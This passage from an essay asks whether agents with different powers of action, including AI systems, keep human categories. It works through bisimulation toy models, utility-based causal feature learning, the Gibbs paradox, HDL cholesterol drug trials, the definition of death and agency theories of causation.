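The overall figure for x₁ and x₃ is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. The agent could also store something other than two of the original bits, such as whether x₁ equals x₂, but no alternative reaches 95%. Two bits of memory allow only four groups, so some of the eight microstates must share a group. Merging two microstates lowers the figure least when they differ only in x₂, and storing x₁ and x₃ merges exactly those pairs.

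A person who can perform only the 1–2 swap tracks x₁ and x₂. The agent can do everything this person can do, but its partition cuts across the person's and omits one of the two bits in the human category. If the person asks what the 1–2 swap will do, the agent can do no better than chance. This failure is hard to see from the agent's overall score of 95%.

Whether the agent keeps the human category depends on how often it uses each swap, not just on whether it can make the 1–3 swap. It drops x₂ because it uses the 1–3 swap more often than the 1–2 swap. If the frequencies were reversed, it would keep x₂ and drop x₃. A system with new powers might therefore keep human categories as long as it spent most of its time on tasks that people also do.

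Learning may limit how many distinctions an agent makes more than storage does. An agent able to swap the first bit with any of twenty others would need about two million groups, but only 21 bits to record which group it was in. Each distinction also takes data and computation to learn, and a learner has less reason to learn those it rarely uses.

### When neither repertoire contains the other

An AI system may lack a power that people have, even if it has many that they don't. For example, a system might be able to swap the first bit with any of a thousand other bits but not with the second. Its partition has an enormous number of groups, but none of them depends on x₂, so it doesn't refine the partition of a person who can swap bits 1 and 2. The number of distinctions a system draws is therefore weak evidence that it draws the human ones.

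But refinement doesn't require nested repertoires. Suppose a system's only action is to move every bit one place to the left, with the first bit going to the end. It can't perform the 1–2 swap, but one move brings x₂ to the first position and two moves bring x₃ there. The system has to track all three bits, so it keeps the human category even though it lacks the human action. Similarly, an agent that can only copy the second bit onto the first sorts states into the same four groups as an agent that can only swap the two bits.

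Agents with very different bodies can need the same categories for a task. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, discusses a robot that sees a chessboard through a camera and acts by moving its joints. He argues that it must learn to represent the position of the pieces in the same way regardless of its gripper or number of joints. This argument concerns what a general-purpose agent would need, but it fits the formal picture, because two robots that can both make every legal move can run the same tests within the game even if they share no motor commands.

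### Actions that an agent stops using

Bisimulation takes account of every action, including ones that no sensible agent would choose. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, considers this too pessimistic for many purposes and defines an alternative, on-policy bisimulation, based on a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Two states are equivalent if, under the policy, they give the same average reward and the same chances of moving into each group of equivalent states. An action that the policy never selects therefore does not affect the groups.

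In the three-bit world, this is enough to reverse the result for nested repertoires. Suppose a lit lamp adds 1 to the agent's payoff, the agent makes one choice and then stops, and using the 1–2 swap subtracts 0.3. A second agent has the same swap and a lever that sets the first bit to 1. Using the lever subtracts 0.1 if x₃ = 1 and 0.2 if x₃ = 0.

| Microstate | Agent with only the swap | Agent with the swap and the lever |
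|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Does nothing, gets 1 | Does nothing, gets 1 |
| Lamp off, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | Swaps, gets 0.7 | Pulls the lever, gets 0.9 |
| Lamp off, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | Swaps, gets 0.7 | Pulls the lever, gets 0.8 |
| Lamp off, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | Does nothing, gets 0 | Pulls the lever, gets 0.9 |
| Lamp off, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | Does nothing, gets 0 | Pulls the lever, gets 0.8 |

When the lamp is off, the agent with only the swap sorts microstates by x₂, and the agent with the lever sorts them by x₃. Their partitions cross-cut even though the second agent can still swap and has no memory limit. It doesn't need x₂ because pulling the lever is always better than swapping. If the lever broke, the second agent would have to swap without knowing when swapping would help.

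Grouping by actual behaviour can hide other differences. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example. In one state, an agent chooses equally often between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. In another state, it always takes an action with a reward of ½. The average rewards are equal, and on-policy bisimulation assigns the two states a distance of zero.

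Castro accepts that counting every action is desirable when someone needs a guarantee of safe behaviour. An operator who might order the second agent to use the swap has a similar reason to want x₂ kept, though the agent's own task provides no such reason.

### Different effects and different preferences

Two agents can also disagree because they care about different outcomes. Suppose a person watches the lamp that shows the first bit, while an AI system watches one that shows the third. If neither can act, the person tracks x₁ and the system tracks x₃, so their partitions cross-cut even though their repertoires are the same. If both can make both swaps, each can bring any bit to the position it cares about, so each must track all three. A rich enough set of actions can therefore make agents with different goals need the same distinctions. If memory is limited, goals matter again because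 they affect which bits each agent needs most often.

*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) builds an agent's preferences into the definition of a macro-variable. In its invented example, a person can smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke, and the effect variable is age at death in four bands. The chance of dying before fifty is 2.6% with Marlboro, 2.4% with another brand and 0.1% without smoking. Standard causal feature learning keeps the two brands apart because their probabilities are not exactly equal. It also merges dying before fifty with dying after ninety, because the two are equally likely under each option. Kinney and Watson consider both results wrong for most practical purposes.

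Under their rule, two interventions are equivalent if both maximise the agent's expected utility or if neither does. Two outcomes are equivalent if the agent values them equally whatever caused them. With their utilities, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. The rule therefore groups the two kinds of smoking together because neither is the best option, even though the agent prefers Marlboro to other brands. Not smoking is in a separate group.

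Kinney and Watson's rule implies that gaining an option can erase a distinction between existing ones, though they don't discuss this case. If a new treatment had an expected utility of 2,000, it would be the only member of the "best" group, and not smoking would join both kinds of smoking in the other group. The distinction between smokers and non-smokers would disappear because the rule keeps only what an agent needs to pick the best option. An agent that sometimes had to settle for second best would need more.

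Under this rule, a difference in preferences alone can make two partitions cut across each other. A person who liked Marlboro enough for it to be the best option would group other brands with not smoking. Neither that partition nor the original one refines the other.

Kinney and Watson also compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated samples in which the cause took the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. Causal feature learning merged −1 with 1, while their own method merged −2 with 2, so the partitions cross-cut even though they came from the same data. Both partitions grouped observations, and experiments would still be needed to turn them into causal groupings. Kinney and Watson also chose the utilities themselves. The simulation therefore shows that the two methods can diverge, but not how often they would.

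Kinney and Watson's other test used 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature data from the equatorial Pacific. Causal feature learning had found four wind patterns in these data, including a westerly one that leads to El Niño. For their own method, they specified an agent with a strong preference for sea temperatures near 26°C and set the number of clusters to four. In the resulting maps, they saw only an extreme version of the westerly pattern stand out. They conclude that such an agent divides the winds into those that bring El Niño and all the rest.

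One could object that a method that takes an agent's preferences as input will only reflect those preferences and discover nothing about the Pacific. Kinney and Watson reply that discovery is always directed at some goal. The objection has some force in science, since meteorologists with different preferences would presumably still want to share a map. It matters less for comparing agents. If an AI system's categories depend on its goals, some of the differences between its categories and human ones will come from those goals, and giving people the same powers of action would not remove those differences.

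### States that are almost equivalent

Bisimilarity requires exact equality, so Ferns and colleagues point out that a small change in an estimated probability can make two bisimilar states count as different. They replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. For the action on which two states differ most, the distance combines the difference in reward with the difference in where the action leads. States at distance zero are bisimilar, and an agent can cluster states that lie within some tolerance of each other.

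The distance limits how much an agent can lose by merging states. Ferns and colleagues' bound implies that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and future rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, two states at distance 0.01 differ by at most 0.1 in expected total reward under the best policy. But Castro, Kastner, Panangaden and colleagues (2023) note in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that distances of this kind do not ensure that dissimilar states have dissimilar values. An agent that relies on them may therefore keep many states apart for no practical benefit.

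A tolerance also fails to determine a single partition, because similarity isn't transitive. Suppose an action lights a lamp with probability 0.50 in state A, 0.54 in state B and 0.58 in state C, and the tolerance is 0.05. B is similar to both A and C, but A and C are not similar to each other. An agent that wants as few groups as possible can put B with either A or C, so two agents with the same actions, effect and tolerance could end up with cross-cutting categories by accident. In larger problems they would probably not even find the smallest set of groups. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

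A new action can make this outcome necessary rather than accidental. Suppose people have grouped A with B, and an AI system has a further action that lights the lamp with probability 0.90 in A and 0.50 in both B and C. The system can no longer group A with B. If it also minimizes the number of groups, it puts B with C, which cuts across the human partition even though the system's repertoire includes every human action.

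B and C differ by only 0.04 on the action that people have, so the system can still predict the result of that action almost as well as before. By comparison, the agent that dropped x₂ to save memory could only guess. The loss of accuracy stays small whenever the system's repertoire contains the human one and every pair of states in each of its groups passes the tolerance test for every action. But if a clustering method only requires each state to be similar to some other member of its group, small differences can add up. A chain of states at 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and so on up to 0.98 could form a single group, which would include states in which the lamp almost never lights and states in which it almost always does.

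## What happened to human categories when people gained new interventions?

People can now separate gases that once seemed identical, change the make-up of their blood with drugs and keep a body breathing after its brain has failed. Someone living after one of these interventions became possible can do roughly everything that someone living before it could, and more. We can therefore use history to test the result that adding interventions to an agent's repertoire refines its categories. The test is imperfect because later generations also know more, measure more and sometimes want different things.

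### Mixing two gases

A box has a partition down the middle, with one mole of gas on each side at the same pressure and at 300 K. Someone removes the partition and the gases spread through each other. If they are different gases, the entropy of the box rises. Entropy is a measure of how many microstates fit a macroscopic description, given by Boltzmann's formula S = k ln W, where W is the volume of those microstates and k is a constant. Removing the partition gives every molecule twice as much room, so W doubles once for each molecule in the box. For two moles,

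ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 2 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 11.5 J/K

where R, the gas constant, is k times the number of molecules in a mole.

If both halves contain the same gas, the entropy increase is zero. The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the increase for different gases doesn't depend on how different they are. It stays at 11.5 J/K however similar the gases are, then drops to zero when they are identical. This is one of several puzzles known as the Gibbs paradox. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) lists others, including whether entropy grows in proportion to the size of a system. Textbooks usually credit quantum mechanics with the solution, because it treats particles of the same kind as indistinguishable. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had already explained the jump without quantum mechanics.

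The explanation depends on what counts as undoing the mixing. To undo the mixing of different gases, someone has to return the molecules of each gas to their original half, which takes work. With a single gas, they only have to put the partition back. That restores the original thermodynamic description, which lists quantities such as volume, pressure and the amount of each gas, even though many molecules have changed sides. Entropy therefore belongs to a group of microstates rather than to any one of them. Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong, because they have placed it in different groups.

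As an illustration, he supposes that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that only the second dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Today's chemists can't deliberately prepare either kind or tell which one they have. They assign zero entropy change to mixing argon with argon, which agrees with every measurement they can make.

A century later, whifnium is available, and someone makes a piston out of it. The second kind of argon passes through the piston but the first kind does not, so the first kind pushes the piston along as it expands to fill the box. With one mole at 300 K, the work is

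W = RT ln 2 ≈ 1.7 kJ

Another piston, made of a different invented element, lets through only the first kind of gas and yields the same amount of work from the second kind. The total is about 3.5 kJ, which is the temperature multiplied by the 11.5 J/K of mixing entropy and is enough to lift a 10 kg weight about 35 metres. The energy enters the gas as heat from the room. Experimenters without the pistons get no work from an identical box.

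The new categories refine the old ones. The later chemists sort boxes by how much of each argon is in each half, and they can recover the old category by ignoring the difference between the two argons. Jaynes points out that if they don't use the pistons, they can still assign zero entropy to the mixing of argon and correctly predict everything the old equipment can do.

This stops working as soon as someone else uses the pistons on the same gas. An observer who knows of only one argon would see 3.5 kJ of heat leave the room and turn entirely into work while the argon apparently stayed the same, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. For the person with the pistons, the argon has gone from separated to mixed, and its gain in entropy balances the room's loss. Jaynes therefore restates the second law as a limit on what people can reproducibly achieve by manipulating the variables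 they have chosen. He advises anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have missed.

Jaynes says that the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, very nearly made this story real, and that textbooks were confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing them. But new tools can only make existing physical differences matter to an agent. If two samples are identical, no apparatus can sort their molecules by which sample they came from without following each one along its whole path.

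### Heat, work and the powers of an agent

James Clerk Maxwell similarly wrote in 1878 that calling two gases the same means only that no known reaction distinguishes them, and that someone may later find a way to separate them. *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics* (Myrvold, 2011) quotes these remarks and develops them into a general account of thermodynamics.

Maxwell extended the point from gases to energy. He described dissipated energy as energy that we cannot "lay hold of and direct at pleasure". A neatly written notebook, he wrote, looks confused to a stranger who can read, but not to its owner or to someone who can't read. Likewise, the idea of dissipated energy would occur only to a being that can control some forms of energy but not others. It would not occur to a being that could use none of nature's energy, or to one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right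 moment.

Myrvold calls heat and work means-relative concepts because they depend on the means an agent has for gathering information about a system and manipulating it. On this account, work is energy transferred by changing something the agent controls, such as the position of a wall, and heat is energy transferred in any other way. An agent that gained finer control would count as work some of what it used to count as heat. Maxwell thought the distinction would vanish for a being that could handle individual molecules. Such a being could still understand what people mean by heat, but it would have to know what people can and can't control, because it wouldn't need the concept to manipulate a gas itself.

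Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔ^cs*, treats the thermodynamic concepts of heat, work and entropy as relative to a class of manipulations. He denies that such a theory could be fundamental, because physics itself doesn't mark any variables as manipulable and a designation of this kind "must be added" (quoted in a review in the MaRDI portal's entry for the paper).

Critics worry that the means-relative view makes entropy subjective. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, cite the philosopher David Albert, who asks why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee. The means-relative view doesn't imply that it would. The milk spreads whatever anyone knows, and an agent's abilities determine only how much work it could have obtained as the milk spread. In the talk *Foundations of Physics @Harvard*, Myrvold distinguishes two subjects that are both called thermodynamics.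 One concerns what agents with limited means can achieve, and the other concerns why physical systems settle into equilibrium. Albert's question belongs to the second, where appealing to anyone's information would indeed be absurd.

Jaynes answers the charge of subjectivity by noting that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what they know about fish. Robertson and Prunkl distinguish being relative from being subjective. In special relativity, the time between two events depends on the frame of reference, but all observers agree on what it is in any given frame. Similarly, everyone can agree on how much work a given set of operations can extract from the box. The person without pistons isn't mistaken about that amount but has fewer operations available.

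The reply answers the charge of subjectivity but leaves open how much the categories would change as agents gained new powers. Robertson and Prunkl think Maxwell overestimated this change. They argue that quantum mechanics allows a distinction between heat and work that doesn't mention human abilities. They also note that people can now manipulate single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. One explanation is Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information raises entropy elsewhere by at least k ln 2. A device that sorted molecules would therefore raise entropy when it erased its records. Physicists widely accept the principle, but the philosophers John Earman and John Norton have argued that the usual proofs of it assume the second law. Myrvold agrees with them that nobody has yet shown from independent physics that Maxwell's molecule-handling being is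 impossible. If it is impossible, heat and work will remain useful categories even for agents with far finer control than people have.

### One total and two kinds of cholesterol

The cholesterol example that recurs in the literature on macro-variables comes from Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call manipulating a variable ambiguous when setting its value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. They use invented figures to show how much this ambiguity can matter.

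| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and about 48% of the population has heart disease. Among untreated people with medium total cholesterol, about 61% have it. A treatment that brings total cholesterol to medium could lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it changes HDL and LDL.

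A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial tested only one drug, it would produce a single clear number, and nothing in the data would show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer would be either the whole range of effects or "can't tell".

Allowing for ambiguous manipulations leaves more questions unanswered. They consider four measured variables: total cholesterol, heart disease, a disease caused by HDL and another caused by LDL. That makes twelve questions about how changing one variable would affect another. If they assume every manipulation is unambiguous, their method gives answers to six, all "no effect". If they allow for ambiguity, it gives only two. But two of the answers it no longer gives were false. For example, changing total cholesterol through HDL does affect the disease that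 HDL causes.

Doctors dealt with the ambiguity of total cholesterol by measuring its parts. HDL and LDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. The amounts they carry, plus a smaller amount in other particles, add up to the total, so measuring them separately refines the old variable. It also seemed to give doctors two separate treatment targets, since people with high LDL had more heart attacks and people with high HDL had fewer. Statins lowered LDL and prevented heart attacks. Drug companies then looked for ways to raise HDL.

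### Raising HDL

Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, gave 15,067 patients a statin with or without torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that the drug raised HDL cholesterol by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. It also lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%, and both changes should have helped.

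The trial ended early, in December 2006, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib. The rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and the death rate 58% higher. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points in events and 0.4 points in deaths, after a median of 550 days.

Torcetrapib had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and increased sodium and the hormone aldosterone. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* attributes these changes to an action of the drug unrelated to CETP. The trial was a poor test of HDL because using torcetrapib to raise HDL was also an intervention on blood pressure.

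Some researchers doubted that side effects could account for the whole result. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that they would have had to cancel large expected benefits from both HDL and LDL and also cause the extra deaths. Its calculation just adds percentages, and it assumes that HDL protects people as strongly as the observational studies suggested, which was the point in dispute. Dalcetrapib, a weaker drug of the same type, provides a better reason for doubt. According to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*, it raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, which is much closer to an intervention on HDL alone, but patients who took it did no better. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* recounts that niacin, an older drug that raises HDL, also failed to reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths when two large trials added it to statins.

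Genes provide a different kind of test, called Mendelian randomisation. People inherit variants more or less at random, so comparing those with and without a variant that raises HDL is a little like running a trial that began at conception. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to a variant in LIPG, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL, and to a score combining fourteen common variants. The table gives odds ratios for a heart attack as *CANHEART* reports them, with 95% intervals for the genetic results. A ratio below 1 means lower risk.

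| Genetic difference | Expected from observational studies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the LIPG variant, which raises HDL | 0.87 | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| HDL higher by one standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL higher by one standard deviation | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

Many people took this to mean that LDL causes heart attacks and HDL does not. The result for the LIPG variant was weaker evidence than it looked, because the expected value of 0.87 lay just outside its interval, so the data were still consistent with an effect nearly that large. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* later examined the same variant in 122,733 people with coronary disease, about six times as many cases, and found an odds ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.86 to 0.95), close to what the observational studies had predicted.

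This doesn't restore HDL as a target either. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links the variant to higher levels of particles rich in triglycerides, another kind of fat, so carriers differ from other people in more than their HDL. These particles probably increase risk, so they are unlikely to explain the protection, but the enzyme might have other effects. Genetic interventions can be as ambiguous as drugs, because variants affecting HDL or triglycerides often change several kinds of particle at once and don't show which one is responsible (*Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol*).

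Anacetrapib, another CETP drug, did reduce heart attacks. Its outcome trial, REVEAL, which reported in 2017, gave about 30,000 patients the drug or a placebo. Over about four years, 10.8% of those on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. The drug doubled HDL cholesterol, but it also lowered the cholesterol in all other particles, and this reduction alone would have produced about the same benefit. The newest drug in the family, obicetrapib, has been developed mainly to lower LDL. In BROADWAY, a trial that reported in 2025, it lowered LDL cholesterol by about a third relative to placebo. Its developers set up a larger trial, PREVAIL, to find out whether it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

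The AEGIS-II trial tested a more direct approach, infusing the main protein of HDL into the blood of patients who had just had a heart attack. The trial enrolled more than 18,000 patients, and its 2024 results showed that 4.8% of those given the protein died of cardiovascular causes or had another heart attack or a stroke within 90 days, compared with 5.2% of those given a placebo. This difference was small enough to be due to chance.

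Doctors therefore still use "high HDL" to estimate a patient's risk, but few now prescribe drugs to raise it. This resembles the bars in Chalupka and colleagues' images, where an observer needs distinctions that someone making the images can ignore. The match is imperfect because HDL may still matter in a way the measurement misses. HDL cholesterol is a measure of how much cholesterol the particles carry, not how well they remove it from artery walls, so two drugs that both raise it might affect removal differently.

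CETP drugs also exposed a problem with using LDL cholesterol to measure risk. Doctors can measure the amount of cholesterol in LDL or count the harmful particles, each of which carries one molecule of a protein called apoB. The two measures usually rise and fall together. In *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins With Lipoprotein Levels and Cardiovascular Risk* (2017), Ference and colleagues found that genetic variants mimicking the combination of a CETP drug and a statin lowered LDL cholesterol more than apoB, and that the reduction in risk tracked the drop in apoB. Two patients can match on one measure and differ on the other, so the two measures group patients differently. This difference became more important when an intervention could change one measure more than the other.

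### Heartbeat and brain function

Before the middle of the twentieth century, doctors had little reason to ask whether death was the end of the heartbeat or the end of brain function. If the brain failed, breathing stopped, and the heart stopped within minutes for lack of oxygen. If the heart stopped first, the brain failed within minutes, so doctors soon reached the same conclusion whichever sign they used.

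The mechanical ventilator made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped functioning. The ventilator pushes air into the lungs, replacing the brain's control of breathing, and the heart generates its own rhythm and can go on beating if it has oxygen. During the 1950s, hospitals began to see patients with beating hearts and no detectable brain function. In 1959, the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 of them and called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Heart surgery had meanwhile produced patients with stopped hearts and functioning brains.

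| | Brain able to function | Brain function lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Heart beating | Ordinary life | Once lasted minutes; with a ventilator, can last days or longer |
| Heart stopped | Once lasted minutes; with a heart-lung machine, can last through an operation | Ordinary death |

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a report by a Harvard Medical School committee, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Patients had to show no response even to painful stimuli, no movement or unassisted breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity served as confirmation. Doctors had to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. The committee wanted a new criterion because it considered these patients a burden on their families and on hospitals, and because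 outdated criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. The first human heart transplant had taken place the year before.

In the United States, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law, defined death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". British doctors had adopted a narrower test of the brainstem, the part of the brain that controls breathing and makes consciousness possible. A patient whose brainstem has failed while some activity continues higher in the brain could be dead by the British standard and alive by the American one.

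A doctor who records heartbeat and brain function separately has a finer classification than either the old or the modern test for death provides. But the law needs a yes-or-no answer, and the modern answer does not simply subdivide the categories of the old test, which was whether the heart is beating. A patient on a ventilator with no brain function has a heartbeat but counts as dead, while a patient on a heart-lung machine has no heartbeat but counts as alive. The two tests agree about almost every death that occurred before 1950. They disagree about states that hardly existed until people could produce them, and the earlier use of the word "death" did not determine how to classify those states.

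Unlike the argon case, which pistons settled, the dispute over when a patient is dead could not be settled by experiments, because people disagreed about what the category was for. Once a person is declared dead, doctors stop treatment and may remove organs, the family may bury the body, and heirs inherit the property. When the signs of death all appeared together, one category served all these purposes. In *The Dead Donor Rule and Organ Transplantation* (2008), the bioethicists Robert Truog and Franklin Miller proposed separating organ removal from the rest. They argued that the ethics of taking vital organs should depend on consent and a valid decision to withdraw life support, not on whether the donor is already dead.

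Defenders of the brain criterion originally argued that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism and soon falls apart. The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in *Chronic "Brain Death"* (1998), which collected about 175 cases where the body had survived for at least a week after the diagnosis, in one case for more than fourteen years. In 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that criterion, so she was legally alive there while still legally dead in California. Her body went through puberty before her heart stopped in 2018, more than four years after the diagnosis.

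The tests are also disputed. Some patients who meet the standard criteria still have a working hypothalamus, which releases hormones that control the body's salt and water, so they haven't lost "all functions of the entire brain". A committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which produced the American model law, tried to resolve such problems but suspended its work in 2023 without agreement. That year, new guidelines from American medical societies allowed doctors to declare death even if the hypothalamus still works.

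The word "irreversible" also causes difficulty, because it refers to what people can do. In 1900, someone whose heart had stopped for three minutes was dead for all practical purposes. Today, a shock from a defibrillator may revive a patient in the same condition. In a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons can now declare a donor dead because the heart has stopped, block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to restore circulation to the other organs. Supporters say that circulation has ended permanently in the sense that matters, because nobody will restore it to the brain. Critics reply that restarting circulation shows that its loss was not irreversible. In 2021, the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the practice.

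The brain criterion could face the same difficulty. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (2019), Vrselja and colleagues pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours and restored some activity in their cells. They found no sign of the coordinated electrical activity associated with consciousness, but they had added drugs that suppress nerve-cell firing, so the experiment does not show how much function could return. If such function did return, doctors would have to decide whether to reclassify the state or redefine death again.

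### Why the outcomes differed

The formal result on nested repertoires fits the gas case best, because the later chemists could still perform every old action and both generations cared about the same effect, the work they could extract. With HDL, the effect of interest also stayed the same, but people had assumed that changing a predictor of that effect would change the effect itself, and the new drugs showed that it didn't do so reliably. For death, the formal result applies to the detailed medical description but not to the legal category, which has only two groups and serves several competing purposes.

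Intervention also played a less direct role historically than it does in the formal models. Scientists had separated HDL from LDL in centrifuges by about 1950, decades before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower LDL. Physicists identified isotopes before they could separate useful quantities of them. In both cases, people drew the distinction because they could measure it, though measuring it required new apparatus and some physical handling of samples. The distinction came to matter in practice later, when people could change the quantities separately. Death was different, because the use of ventilators created the patients who forced doctors to draw the distinction.

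These cases are in the literature because something striking happened in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new intervention disrupts an old category. A fair estimate would require a list of interventions chosen without knowing their effects on human concepts, and many of those would have left the concepts unchanged. Microwave ovens heat food in a way that fire can't, but cooks still describe food as hot. Physicists still routinely use temperature and pressure, even though people can now move single atoms.

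## Do shared powers of action explain human concepts?

People everywhere distinguish hot from cold, heavy from light and alive from dead, and people everywhere have roughly the same hands. One argument connects the two facts:

1. Humans have similar bodies and, within a society, similar tools, so their intervention repertoires are similar.
2. People form and keep concepts because concepts help them control things.
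3. Which concepts help an agent control things depends on what the agent can change.
4. Humans therefore have similar concepts because they have similar repertoires.

The third premise has the most support. Cohen's domino robot, for example, needs distances in its summary if it can slide the pieces, but not if it always places them at a fixed spacing. Goals, memory and frequency of use also affect which distinctions an agent needs, so its range of possible actions is one influence among several. The second premise is a psychological claim that may be false of many concepts. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the other things humans share would not have produced the same concepts on their own.

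### Causation itself, or only the choice of variables

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended a much stronger connection between agency and causation in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, so the barometer reading doesn't cause the storm. Pearl's do-operator leads to the same conclusion, but Pearl starts with a model that already contains causal links, whereas Menzies and Price want to derive the links from the agent's point of view.

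Menzies and Price's title compares causation to colour. On one traditional view, being red means looking red to normal observers in normal conditions. Similarly, Menzies and Price define a causal relation by the role it plays for agents. An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is already a causal notion. They reply that people directly experience doing one thing to achieve another and can learn what "bringing about" means from that experience, much as they learn "red" from examples.

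The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that whether an act is free doesn't determine whether it is a good test of causation. If someone freely takes a pill and their headache goes away because they expected it to, their act doesn't show that the pill's ingredients relieve headaches. A machine that assigns pills at random isn't a free agent, yet it provides a better test. James Woodward, the philosopher most associated with interventionism, therefore defines an intervention by its causal features, regardless of who performs it. His account doesn't try to reduce causation to something non-causal.

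In a later response to Woodward's criticisms, Price maintains that the two accounts are closer than Woodward believes and that the "subjectivity" of the agency view survives. The agent's perspective that matters to Price is very general. It includes, for example, deliberating about the future from what one knows about the past. An AI system that makes plans would share that perspective. So even if the strong thesis is true, it explains at most why agents have a concept of cause. It doesn't explain why humans have the concept of temperature or predict that a machine with different powers would lack that concept. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that agency can't even fully account for when people describe things in causal terms.

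A weaker thesis is that agency influences only which variables people use. Woodward's work is compatible with this. He first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, then changed the definition in 2008 so that X counts as a cause of Y if the original conditions hold in at least one set. Under the newer definition, the choice of variables can't change what causes what, but it can still be good or bad. In a paper on variable choice, Woodward proposes criteria for choosing well, including that interventions on the variables should be well defined. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* illustrates this requirement with total cholesterol, which fails it.

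Woodward has in mind interventions that are possible in principle, so the argument about human concepts needs a further step to what a particular agent can do. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that interventionism doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either can't favour the high-level explanations of biology or economics over low-level ones, or it recommends explanations that are too abstract. If possible interventions alone don't lead to variables like "price" or "infection", something else about people must explain why they use them. Their repertoire of actions is one candidate, but so are their goals and their limited memories.

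### Earthquakes, seasons and stars

Nobody can set off a large earthquake by moving continental plates, yet people say that moving plates cause earthquakes. Discussing the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, Menzies and Price reply that the real situation resembles others that people can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model of sliding plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* raises a problem for G. H. von Wright's earlier version of this reply. Two galaxies attracting each other are supposed to be similar to a stone falling to the ground, but the similarity is not in how it feels to act on them. If it is that the same kind of cause is at work, the account relies on the notion it was meant to explain.

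This problem doesn't arise for Woodward, since his interventions don't need a human agent. We can use Newton's theory of gravity to work out what would happen to the tides if the Moon were twice as far away, and that is enough to make sense of the claim that the Moon causes the tides.

The objection is less of a problem for the weaker thesis, because an agent can need a category for something it can't change. A farmer can't change the season but has to distinguish spring from autumn, because sowing the same seed has different results in each. Likewise, someone who can't stop an earthquake can choose to build a house of timber or brick, and how much that choice matters depends on how likely an earthquake is. The test for grouping microstates in the three-bit world also didn't require an agent to be able to set the bit that made the difference.

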